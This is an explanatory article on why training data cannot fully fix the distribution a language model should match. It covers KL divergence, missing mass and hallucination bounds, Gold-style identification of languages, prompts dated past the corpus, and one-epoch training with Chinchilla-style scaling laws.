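# How language models generalise beyond their training data when the data do not fix the target distribution

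## What is a language model trained to match?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it returns a probability for every word that could come next. The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which are neural networks with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these parameters by having the network repeatedly predict existing text, mostly from the web. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) puts the size of these training collections at trillions to tens of trillions of words and word-parts.

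The training text is large but finite. People type things into language models that nobody has written before, and the models return probabilities for those inputs too. Generalisation is how a model behaves on inputs that its training did not include. Whether it generalises well depends on what its output ought to match, and there is more than one candidate.

### Tokens, texts and prompts

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split. Byte pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which is split into "high" and "est". English text has roughly one token per word, but German has more. Jurafsky and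 Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein.

Their running example of prediction is the phrase "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Add "all" to the phrase, run the model again, and "the" now has probability 0.77. The two-word continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The chain rule of probability carries this on to any length:

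p(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Here w₁ is the first token, w_T is the last, and the vertical bar means "given". A program that only predicts the next token therefore fixes a probability for every possible text. In the older, formal sense, a language model is such a distribution over finite strings. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) mentions one pathological exception, a predictor that gives some probability to texts that never end, but the models in common use avoid this.

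To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A prompt is text that someone puts at the front before this begins. Mathematically, the prompt is a condition. The model's distribution over continuations is its distribution over whole texts, restricted to those that begin with the prompt and rescaled to sum to one. Prompting is almost enough by itself to produce question answering. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and a cue for an answer, "Charles" is a likely token, because the web contains many questions followed by answers.

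Developers silently put a system prompt in front of what the user types, so the user's text is seldom the whole prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, and Jurafsky and Martin report that the one for Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. The rescaling divides by the probability of the prompt, so it is undefined for a prompt outside the distribution's support, the set of texts with non-zero probability. A neural network still outputs probabilities for such a prompt.

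### Loss and KL divergence

Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The training procedure averages these losses over many tokens and adjusts the parameters to lower the average, which is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. At every position the model receives the true preceding text, regardless of what it predicted earlier.

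Suppose that only three tokens can follow "She poured a cup of".

| Next token | True frequency | Model's probability | Loss when it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| coffee | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| water | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.609 |

Weighting each loss by how often it occurs gives an average of 0.887 nats. A perfect model, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, would still pay 0.802, because the next word really is uncertain. That unavoidable part is the entropy of the text. The remaining 0.085 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the text comes from another. With p for the true distribution and q for the model's,

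KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over the possible tokens w. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if the model rules out something that does occur. Since the entropy does not depend on the model, reducing the cross-entropy and reducing the KL divergence are the same task. Over longer texts the divergences add up position by position, and each context counts in proportion to how often it turns up.

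The true frequencies are known in the toy example but not for real text, so nobody can tell how much of a loss measured on real text is entropy and how much is the model's error. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported losses on the company's own program code, which had been kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. OpenAI treats this loss as its main measure of progress in pretraining, and reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. It also acknowledges that it does not know the entropy, which is the lowest loss a model could reach.

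### Corpus, source, target, deployment

"The distribution" that a model should match can mean four different things. A coin example, adapted from Wagner and Abend with invented numbers, shows the differences. The coin lands heads 60% of the time. People who write about coin tosses like to write about heads, so in the long run 70% of written reports are of heads. A developer trains a model on a sample of 1,000 reports, of which 712 are of heads. Customers then ask the model about loaded dice.

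The 1,000 reports are the corpus. Matching the corpus exactly would be a poor aim, because the model would then reproduce those reports and give every other text a probability of zero.

The 70% belongs to the source distribution, the process from which the corpus is treated as a sample. For a real model, this process has many steps. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare it to a camera pointed at the world. Events happen, people put some of them on the internet, and developers scrape the pages, filter them and cut them into tokens. The model learns to predict the output of this whole process. The source distribution is also a hypothesis, since nobody actually drew the web at random from a distribution. Wagner and Abend admit that a single persistent distribution behind the data is probably an oversimplification, because language keeps changing.

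The target distribution is the distribution over text that people would like the model to match, and it depends on their purpose. Someone who wants the truth about the coin wants 60%. The source may be a good target for continuing a story as a human would, but it is often not a good one for stating facts. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which language models leaned towards calling bananas green, presumably because people who write about yellow bananas leave the colour out. The target also covers prompts that the source does not. A user whose prompt nobody has ever written before still wants a sensible continuation, and some continuations are better than others.

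The dice example belongs to the deployment distribution, which covers only the prompts a model receives in use. This distribution changes with the customers and the product, and a developer can change it quickly by rewriting the system prompt.

Held-out loss measures how closely the model matches the source distribution, because the held-out text comes from the same collection as the training text. In the example, a model that answers "heads" with probability 0.7 has the lowest possible loss, even though it is wrong about the coin. Its loss also provides no information about dice.

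### From predicting text to producing responses

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict collected text. Developers of assistants then use instruction tuning, which applies the same cross-entropy loss to instructions paired with good responses. The next stage is preference training, in which people judge which of several responses is better. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model according to scores for its output, to make the kind of response people prefer more likely.

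Wagner and Abend argue that these later stages change the task. Pretraining is distribution estimation, which aims to reproduce the frequencies of the source, while an assistant does response prediction, which aims to give one good answer. Suppose a program has to guess an unobserved toss of the coin. If it says "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time, matching the coin's bias, it is right in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always says "heads", it is right in 60%. The better guesser therefore gives "heads" a probability of 1, which should not be read as an estimate of the coin's bias. Preference training also favours concentrating probability on one response. The score is highest when the model puts all probability on the best-rated response, although developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the pretrained distribution.

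The wording of a prompt can change the task. A text predictor given "The keys to the cabinet" should assign "are" and "is" probabilities that match how often each follows that phrase in writing. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the ideal response is the more common word, with near certainty. Estimating the odds of an event is a third task, and Wagner and Abend think asking the model to state a percentage is the only common method whose goal fits it.

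*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that later training moves models away from the distribution of human behaviour. The study used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. It measured how much probability various models gave to what each person did, using the same negative log-probability as in training. Base models, which have had only pretraining, beat their further-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average gaps were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, but they are growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

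Binz and colleagues found that assistants' single best guesses matched people's choices less often than those of the models before further training. Sharper probabilities that miss the noise in human choices therefore cannot fully explain why assistants predict people worse, because sharpening alone would not make the best guess match less often. Further training can also improve predictions of people, depending on the target that the developers choose. Centaur, a model whose further training used human responses from such experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks that were new to it.

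### An argument in three steps

These definitions have worried some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. They were considering using a pretrained model as a research assistant, which would be useful only if it continued new prompts well. They reason as follows.

Text has too many dimensions for any corpus to specify the desired distribution completely, so many models would fit the same data equally well and still differ on other text. Inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a training procedure arrive at one well-fitting model rather than another, decides between them. For example, a bigram model, an old count-based model, predicts each word from the one before it by counting pairs, so it gives probability zero to any pair that the corpus lacks and to every sentence that contains the pair. A common remedy, as van Duijn and colleagues explain,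 is to add a fictitious count of one to every item in the vocabulary. This is an inductive bias supplied by the designer, since nothing in the corpus calls for the extra count.

In practice the gap may matter little as long as prompts resemble the source. Developers mostly train large models for a single epoch, or one pass over the corpus, so nearly every text is new to the model when the model predicts it. The loss is still low, so the model has presumably learned the source distribution well on average, even if in theory the data do not determine it.

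A language model that predicts well on average may still do very badly on some prompts, and the risk is greater for prompts far from the training distribution. For example, all the text in a corpus was written before it was collected, and Hubinger and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model trained on that text can generalise to text from later times. They also say that if people know nothing about a model except that it was trained to predict, "it could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution".

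## Why can no corpus fix a distribution over text?

The argument that no corpus can fully specify a distribution over text starts from the number of possible passages. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, different passages of 50 tokens (two or three English sentences). Nearly all of these are gibberish, so a fairer count includes only passages that someone might plausibly write. Entropy gives a rough estimate of their number. If text has an entropy of h nats per token, a passage of T tokens behaves roughly as if the writer had picked it from e^(hT) equally likely passages. If we assume 2 nats per token, or about seven equally likely choices for each token, there are roughly e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, plausible passages of 50 tokens.

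Jurafsky and Martin put training collections at trillions to tens of trillions of tokens, and 10¹³ is in the middle of that range. A corpus of that size contains at most 10¹³ passages of 50 tokens, or one in 3 × 10³⁰ of the plausible ones, even if a new passage starts at every token. The conclusion hardly depends on the assumed entropy. At 1 nat per token there are still 5 × 10²¹ plausible passages of 50 tokens, and doubling the length to 100 tokens brings the number back to 3 × 10⁴³.

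A distribution over many outcomes can still be easy to learn. Fifty tosses of a coin have about 10¹⁵ possible results, yet a single number, the coin's bias, determines all their probabilities, and a few hundred tosses are enough to estimate it. The number of outcomes matters when the frequency of one passage provides no information about the frequency of another. How much a learner can infer from a corpus therefore depends on what it may assume about text.

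### Learning with no assumptions

At one extreme, the learner assumes nothing about the probabilities of K possible outcomes and estimates them from n independent draws. The minimax error is the smallest average error that any method can guarantee, whatever the probabilities are. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) gives this error for KL divergence as about (K − 1)/(2n) nats once n is large compared with K.

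For the three drinks that can follow "She poured a cup of", 100 occurrences of the phrase bring the guaranteed error down to 0.01 nats. If any of 100,000 tokens could follow, it takes a million occurrences to reach 0.05 nats. Some short contexts, such as "one of the", occur that often in a large corpus, but a particular context of 50 tokens usually occurs once or not at all.

For whole passages, K exceeds n by so much that the formula no longer applies, but a simple case shows the scale of the problem. Suppose the source uses only 10¹⁵ of the 3 × 10⁴³ plausible passages, all equally often, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. A corpus of 10¹³ passages contains at most 1% of them, so at least 99% of future text will consist of passages the learner has not seen. For these, the learner can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all the unseen candidates. It therefore assigns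 about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to each unseen passage that the source uses, when the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵. The extra loss is about 65 nats per passage, or 1.3 nats per token.

Copying the frequencies in the corpus would be worse still, with an infinite KL divergence. Adding one to every count, as in bigram models, guarantees an average error of at most (K − 1)/n, which is within a factor of two of the best possible. Van der Hoeven and colleagues show that the difficulty comes entirely from rare outcomes. Raw frequencies work well if every outcome has a probability of at least 32 ln(K/δ)/n, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. With n = 10¹³ samples, K = 3 × 10⁴³ outcomes and δ = 1%, this threshold is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The probability of a typical plausible passage is more than 30 orders of magnitude lower.

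Texts have no maximum length, so the number of possible outcomes is infinite. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020) explain in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* that no sample size then guarantees a small error for every distribution. They measure error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes and lies between 0 and 1. The square of this distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so no sample size guarantees a small KL divergence either. For any single distribution, the error of raw frequencies shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but nobody can say in advance how large the sample must be.

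A learner can still estimate its error from the sample. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of using raw frequencies as the estimate, and this limit depends only on the sample. Apart from a small allowance for chance, it is the sum of the square roots of the observed frequencies, divided by the square root of the sample size. A thousand coin tosses, half of them heads, give a limit of 0.045. A sample in which every item is different gives 1, which is the largest possible distance and so guarantees nothing. A corpus cut into long passages is close to such a sample. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no other estimator, with its own data-based limit, can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor.

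### Missing mass and false statements

Nobody can list everything that a corpus lacks, but we can estimate how often missing items will turn up. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw from a source is an item absent from the sample. Alan Turing estimated it by dividing the number of items that occur exactly once in the sample by the sample size, a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

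Suppose a developer samples 1,000 statements of fact and finds that 200 of them appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 20% of further statements from this source will be new. We can see why by treating each of the 1,000 statements in turn as the latest one drawn and checking whether the other 999 contain the same fact. In 200 cases, or 20%, they do not. For a sample of size n from any distribution, the error of the estimate is of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, or about three percentage points here.

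*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses the missing mass to derive a lower limit on hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. Its example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. No rule would let a reader work out whether this is true. A good text predictor must still give such sentences some probability, because people write about what they eat.

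Suppose that 20% of the lunch reports from the source are new. A calibrated model's probabilities match long-run frequencies, so it must put about 20% of its probability on reports that the corpus lacks. The corpus doesn't show which of these are true, and vastly more of them are false than true, so almost all of the 20% goes to false reports. Calibration here concerns facts, not tokens. Kalai and Vempala point out that old models based on counts of three-word sequences are naturally calibrated token by token, yet mostly generate gibberish.

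Their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With n = 1,000, the last term is 0.22, which is more than the 20%, so the bound is useless for the small example above. With a million documents, 200,000 facts seen once, and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model states falsehoods at least 19% of the time.

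Several of the assumptions make the model's task easier: all the training documents are true, each contains at most one fact, the world does not change, and the model writes without a prompt. The key assumption is regularity, which means that after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala can relax this somewhat, but no unseen statement may be much more likely than the rest. Regularity is a reasonable assumption for facts about what people ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where 572 < 120,523 follows from a rule even if no document contains it. The theorem also does not explain why models invent the titles of articles. Authors and indexes advertise real publications so widely that few should appear only once in a corpus, and Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as the model's limited capacity.

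Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) add prompts and the option of answering "I don't know" to the theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their proof compares writing with a yes-or-no task, which is to classify statements from a mix of true statements from the source and an equal number of random errors. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from correction terms, the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate in this classification. Where facts follow no pattern, the model must classify unseen cases badly, so it must also make many errors when it writes.

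A base model's error rate on birthday questions should be at least about the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in its training data. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is barely higher than this share, so the lower limit can't be raised much.

Both theorems assume that the model is calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes it so. Their argument concerns the responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. If the total probability of these responses differs from how often they occur, multiplying their probabilities by a constant and rescaling the rest would lower the loss. Training that keeps lowering the loss therefore removes the mismatch, as long as the network can represent the multiplication. Kalai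 and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because a system built for another purpose can avoid them altogether. They describe one that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know".

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) show that a model, calibrated or not, very likely puts nearly all of its innovation on falsehoods, where innovation is the total probability the model gives to statements absent from its corpus. They keep the assumptions that true statements are scarce and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose at most one unseen statement in a million is true. Any unseen statement that a model puts probability on is then false with a probability of at least 99.9999%. Spreading the probability over many statements does not help, since nearly all of them are false. With 99% confidence,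 at least 99.99% of the model's innovation falls on falsehoods.

The size of the corpus does not appear in this bound. Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption about probabilities to remove it from theirs. Without that assumption, it remained possible that a large enough corpus would eliminate the problem. In Das and Srivastava's version, more data help only if the model moves probability onto statements it has seen.

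In a small experiment, they trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that people and four language models judged not to be reviews. N-gram models generalise much worse than neural networks, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

In this framework, a statement counts as true if the source could produce it, and regularity means that the corpus gives no information about which unseen statements are true. This assumption rules out successful generalisation. It fits arbitrary facts, such as birthdays or what someone ate for lunch, reasonably well but fits sentences whose validity follows from grammar, arithmetic or common knowledge poorly. The theorems therefore describe the arbitrary part of text, which a model cannot infer when the relevant document is missing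 from the corpus.

### What structure buys

Much text has patterns, which can greatly reduce the data needed to learn its distribution. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (Lin, 2022) works out the simplest case. Learning an arbitrary distribution over sequences of n positions, each with k possible values, to within a total variation distance of ε takes on the order of kⁿ/ε² samples. If the positions are independent, on the order of nk/ε² can suffice. For 50 positions and 100,000 values, the numerator falls from 10²⁵⁰ to 5 million.

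The saving requires an estimator that learns each position separately and multiplies the results. Lin proves that an estimator that uses the frequencies of whole sequences still needs on the order of kⁿ/ε² samples, even when the positions are independent. Simple structure in the source helps the learner only if the learning method exploits it.

Tokens in real text are far from independent, but language models use a different kind of structure. They compute the next-token distribution in every context with the same network and parameters, so training on each passage changes the predictions for many others. This form of inductive bias replaces the hopeless task of estimating 3 × 10⁴³ separate frequencies with that of finding one good next-token rule.

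Small errors in a model's next-token probabilities add up over a text, because the KL divergence for the whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each position. An error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The model then assigns a typical text about 1/22,000 of its true probability.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, ask how small a learner can make this sum. The learner sees n independent texts of H tokens and chooses from a finite list of candidate models. Leaving out constants and the allowance for an unlucky sample, they prove that

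total error ≤ error of the best candidate + H × G × ln(number of candidates) / n

when all positions share one rule. Here G limits how far any candidate may go wrong on a single token: after every possible context, it must give each token at least e^(−G) times its true probability.

Length does not multiply the error of the best candidate. Earlier work, which measured error with the squared Hellinger distance, had found that practical methods could multiply that error by an amount proportional to H, the number of tokens in the text. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the choice of measure. The estimation error does grow in proportion to H, and they prove that no method can avoid this. The estimation error per token therefore stays the same as texts get longer.

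The bound is of little use for a real network. A trillion parameters stored in 16 bits each give 2 to the power of 16 trillion candidates, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 10¹³. For the bound to be useful, the corpus would need far more than 10¹³ independent texts, but a corpus of 10¹³ tokens contains far fewer.

It is even possible to remove length from the number of examples required. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, considers a rule that always picks the same next token in the same context. The learner knows a class of rules that contains the true one, sees complete outputs, and fails on a prompt if it gets a single token of the output wrong. It takes of the order of

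(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples to make the share of failures at most ε, with a chance δ of an unlucky sample. The number d, called the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, measures how rich the class of rules is. The length of the outputs has no effect on the bound. One rule produces every token, so a long output offers more chances to err but also more evidence about the rule.

Human writers do not always choose the same next word. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study rules that choose each token probabilistically from two options, and ask how well a learner can estimate the probability of the last token after M steps. To estimate it to within ε nats, the learner needs no more complete examples than the number of single-step examples that suffice to learn one step to within ε/M nats. For 1,000 steps and a final error of 0.01 nats, this single-step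 error is 0.00001 nats.

Because single steps must meet a stricter standard, for some classes of rules a learner can need little data to reach a given accuracy on one step but arbitrarily many times as much to reach the same accuracy after M steps. A learner who sees only the last token, and not the steps in between, may also need more examples by a factor of order M/ε. Doron-Arad and colleagues give a natural case, in which each token depends on the previous d tokens through a logistic formula. For d² steps, a learner needs roughly d/ε complete examples, or roughly d²/ε examples that show only the last token.

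All these guarantees start from a limited class of rules that does not come from the data. The learner uses the data only to choose a rule from that class. Li and Doron-Arad and colleagues assume that the class contains the true rule. Xu and colleagues allow the true rule to lie outside it, but then the error of the best rule in the class remains however much data the learner has. The guarantees also cover only prompts or texts from the same distribution as the training examples. A learner with a failure rate of one in a thousand may fail on every prompt of a kind that makes up less than a thousandth of that distribution.

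### Identifying a language and generating from it

A learner given an endless supply of examples and a list of candidates that includes the true one may still never identify it. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967, and Dana Angluin later described exactly which lists cause the problem. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) reports that most of the interesting lists do.

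In Gold's setting, a language is a set of valid strings, regardless of how often each one occurs. The learner sees valid strings one at a time, in an order chosen by an opponent who must eventually show every valid string. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It identifies the language if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

An example with integers in place of strings shows how this can fail. One candidate language contains every integer, and each of the others contains every integer from some negative number upwards. The opponent first shows only numbers from −5 upwards. The learner must eventually name the language that starts at −5, since that may be the true language. The opponent then shows −6 and waits until the learner names the language that starts at −6. If the opponent continues like this forever, every integer appears, so the true language is the one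 that contains them all, and the learner has given a wrong answer infinitely often.

In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied an easier task, in which the learner only has to produce valid strings it has not seen, without identifying the language. They proved that for every countable list of infinite languages, a learner can do this from some point on. In the example, the learner can simply name a number larger than any it has seen, since that number is valid in every candidate language. It can keep doing this forever without finding out whether the language has a lowest number.

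This learner never produces −50, even when −50 is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan observed the same weakness in the general algorithm, which starts with a wide range of strings, some of them invalid, and loses range as it becomes reliable. They left open whether a better algorithm could become reliable without losing range. Kalavasis and colleagues say a generator has breadth if it can produce every valid string it has not yet seen. They prove that, for any list of languages that a learner cannot identify, no program that generates text token by token can have breadth and avoid invalid strings. In the number example, a program that produced all the valid negative numbers and no others would reveal where the language stops, and so identify the language.

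Kalavasis and colleagues find the same impossibility for generators that may miss a finite number of valid strings, provided their range of outputs eventually stops changing. With negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid, a generator can achieve both goals for any countable list. If the number learner finds out that −101 is invalid, only 100 candidates remain, and it can eventually identify the right one from ordinary examples. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining may play the role of negative examples for language models.

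Pretraining pushes a model towards breadth, because the KL divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any text the source can produce. On this theory, a model that keeps its divergence finite for every source on such a list will also give some probability to invalid text. That probability may be tiny. The theory counts a generator as a failure even if it could produce only one invalid string in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, and it concerns what happens with unlimited data, so it does not estimate how often a trained model will write something invalid.

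### Prompts with no definite right continuation

In each of these cases there is a right answer that the data may not reveal, such as a frequency, a birthday or the boundary of a language. For other prompts, people have not settled what the right answer would be. Kalai and Vempala mention a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". A user who wants a story needs fifteen names, while a user who wants facts needs to be told that the elves do not exist. Writers who start a sentence like this seldom stop to admit they don't know the names, so names are the more likely continuation in the source. Unlimited text would show exactly how writers continue such openings, but not which continuation the user should get.

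A prompt dated after the corpus ends causes a deeper problem. Suppose a corpus ends in December 2026, and a prompt consists of a real blogger's name, the heading of a post and the date December 2031. Alignment researchers have discussed such prompts because the continuation might contain research nobody has done yet. Intuitively, some continuations are better than others, because the blogger has a recognisable style and known interests, and a reader could reject many continuations as out of character.

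The target distribution is still unclear. It could be the post that the blogger will publish in December 2031, but that is a single text, and the blogger may have stopped writing by then. It could be a range of possible posts, each weighted by its probability given what people know in 2026. Careful forecasters with the same information may disagree about those probabilities, and no text from before 2027 can show which is right. It could also be whatever text follows such a heading in the source.

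Of these, a corpus can teach only the continuation in the source, which is the wrong one for research. The corpus already contains text whose writers pretend to be in the future, such as short stories, forecasts presented as news reports, and encyclopedia articles written as a game on an online forum. Every author in a corpus that ends in 2026 wrote in 2026 or earlier. A model that matches the source perfectly will therefore write what someone in 2026 would write when imitating a post from 2031. More text of the same kind would make the imitation more exact, but an imitation of a research breakthrough can be convincing without being correct.

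One reply is that authors can fake the date only because it is part of the text. Developers could instead record when each document appeared and give the model that date through a separate channel that no author can write to. A story from 2024 set in 2031 would then carry the date 2024. Because the channel's date would be reliable throughout training, the model could learn to treat it as a fact about the world. To ask for a genuine post from 2031, the user would set the channel to 2031.

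Trusted dates would remove the confusion between real and pretended times, but they would not supply any text from 2031. No training document carries that date, so a prompt with it has zero probability under the source, and the corpus places no constraint on how the model continues it. A variant of the proposal gives the model the time elapsed between two documents, so that it might, for example, predict tomorrow's newspaper from today's. A corpus does contain five-year gaps, such as 2016 to 2021, so the model could train on cases with known outcomes. Its answer for 2031 would then depend on the assumption that the next five years will follow from the present as earlier periods followed from what came before them.

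In 2031 the developers could compare the model's answer with what the blogger had published. But a single post would be weak evidence about whether the model had given the right probabilities to all the other posts the blogger might have written.

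## Why does one pass over fresh data keep the loss low?

Although a corpus does not fix the target distribution, large language models predict new text from the same source well. One reason is that in a one-epoch run, the model predicts each text before training on it, so the training loss measures performance on new text.

Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on one batch of texts. Let θₜ be the parameters after t steps and Bₜ₊₁ the next batch.

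1. The parameters θₜ depend only on their random starting values and on the batches B₁ to Bₜ.
2. If the texts are independent draws from the source, Bₜ₊₁ is independent of all earlier batches, and so of θₜ.
3. Knowing θₜ therefore tells us nothing about which texts Bₜ₊₁ contains. Each of them has the same distribution as any other new text from the source.
4. The expected loss of θₜ on Bₜ₊₁, measured before the update, therefore equals the loss of θₜ on the source distribution.

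In symbols,

E[loss of θₜ on Bₜ₊₁ | θₜ] = source loss of θₜ

The batch loss is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average, because the parameters do not yet depend on the batch. Held-out loss is unbiased for the same reason. This holds for any number of parameters, since even a network large enough to memorise the whole corpus cannot have memorised a batch it has not yet trained on.

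The loss on a batch has to be measured before the update, because afterwards the parameters depend on that batch and the loss on it will usually be lower than on new text. A single batch also gives a noisy estimate. If losses vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average over 1,000 texts is typically off by about 0.016 nats. Averaging over several recent batches reduces the noise, but going too far back includes losses from when the model was worse. Komatsuzaki (2019) pointed out in *One Epoch Is All You Need* that the average over a few recent batches is approximately the test loss, so a developer who trains for one epoch hardly needs a separate test set.

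The same reasoning applies to parameter updates. Each update moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on the batch fastest, which is the negative gradient. When the batch is fresh, its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the source loss, so apart from noise, training on fresh text directly reduces the source loss.

### When the next batch is not fresh

Real corpora meet these conditions only roughly. The web contains many copies of the same licences, recipes and news reports. If a batch contains a copy of an earlier text, the model has in effect already trained on it, so the loss is lower than on new text. This low loss is a legitimate part of the source loss, because a source that keeps producing the same licence will produce it again. But it doesn't measure how well the model predicts text that nobody has written before. Careful experimenters remove such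 copies. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained on a corpus without duplicates and deleted every stretch of training text that exactly matched a stretch of test text.

The order of the texts can also cause a problem. If a corpus puts all its encyclopedia articles before its program code, the loss on the first batch of code measures how well a model trained on encyclopedia articles predicts code. Shuffling the corpus solves this. Each new batch is then a random sample of the unused texts, so its loss is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on all of them, even if the corpus itself is not a random sample of anything.

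Developers also change the mixture of texts on purpose. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practices of repeating selected high-quality texts and adding a later phase of training on a specialised subject. The loss on each batch then estimates the loss on the current mixture, so a sudden fall may only mean that the new mixture is easier to predict.

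Finally, documents are not independent. A corpus may contain ten reports of the same football match, or a long book cut into pieces. Training on some of the pieces makes later ones easier to predict than a new book. Dependence within one batch causes no bias, but it adds noise because 1,000 pieces of ten books provide less information about the source than one piece from each of 1,000 books.

### From equal losses to low losses

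The argument so far shows only that training loss and test loss are equal, and both could be high. A model that always gave each of 100,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 11.5 nats per token on both the training text and any other text, however long the training lasted. A network trained on random digits would never get below 2.3 nats per digit. For the loss to become low, the text must contain patterns and the network must have an inductive bias that lets it find them. We know from experiments, not from this argument, that large networks find such patterns in human text.

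A scaling law summarises this discovery in a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one, the Chinchilla law, in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, all of them fresh. E is the minimum loss, which no amount of computation can lower. The second term is the loss added because the model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and the third is the loss added by training on too little data.

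The constants depend on the text, the tokens and the training method. In 2026, Lovelace and colleagues fitted them to 60 one-epoch runs on filtered web text. The models had 15 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on 50 million to 6 billion tokens. The fit gave E = 1.8383, A = 216.58, a = 0.2999, B = 4,964.42 and b = 0.4274. For a model with 250 million parameters, these constants give the following losses in nats per token.

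| Fresh tokens | Floor | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.89 | 4.39 |
| 1 billion | 1.84 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 3.20 |
| 6 billion | 1.84 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 2.82 |

Ten times as much text cuts the data term by about 63%. At 10 trillion tokens, the term would be only 0.014 nats. However, this estimate extends the formula more than a thousand times beyond the data used to fit it, and Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm that their exponents hold at the scale of the largest models.

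In a one-epoch run, the data term is part of both the training loss and the test loss, so it is not the gap between them. A model that has trained on only 100 million tokens predicts the next batch about as badly as it predicts held-out text, and both predictions improve together as training continues.

In principle, E is the entropy of the text, but its fitted value is also a rough estimate at best. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their runs on the same text with stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, the fitted E rose from 1.84 to 2.05, even though the entropy of a text cannot depend on how a model is trained.

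### Early experiments with one epoch

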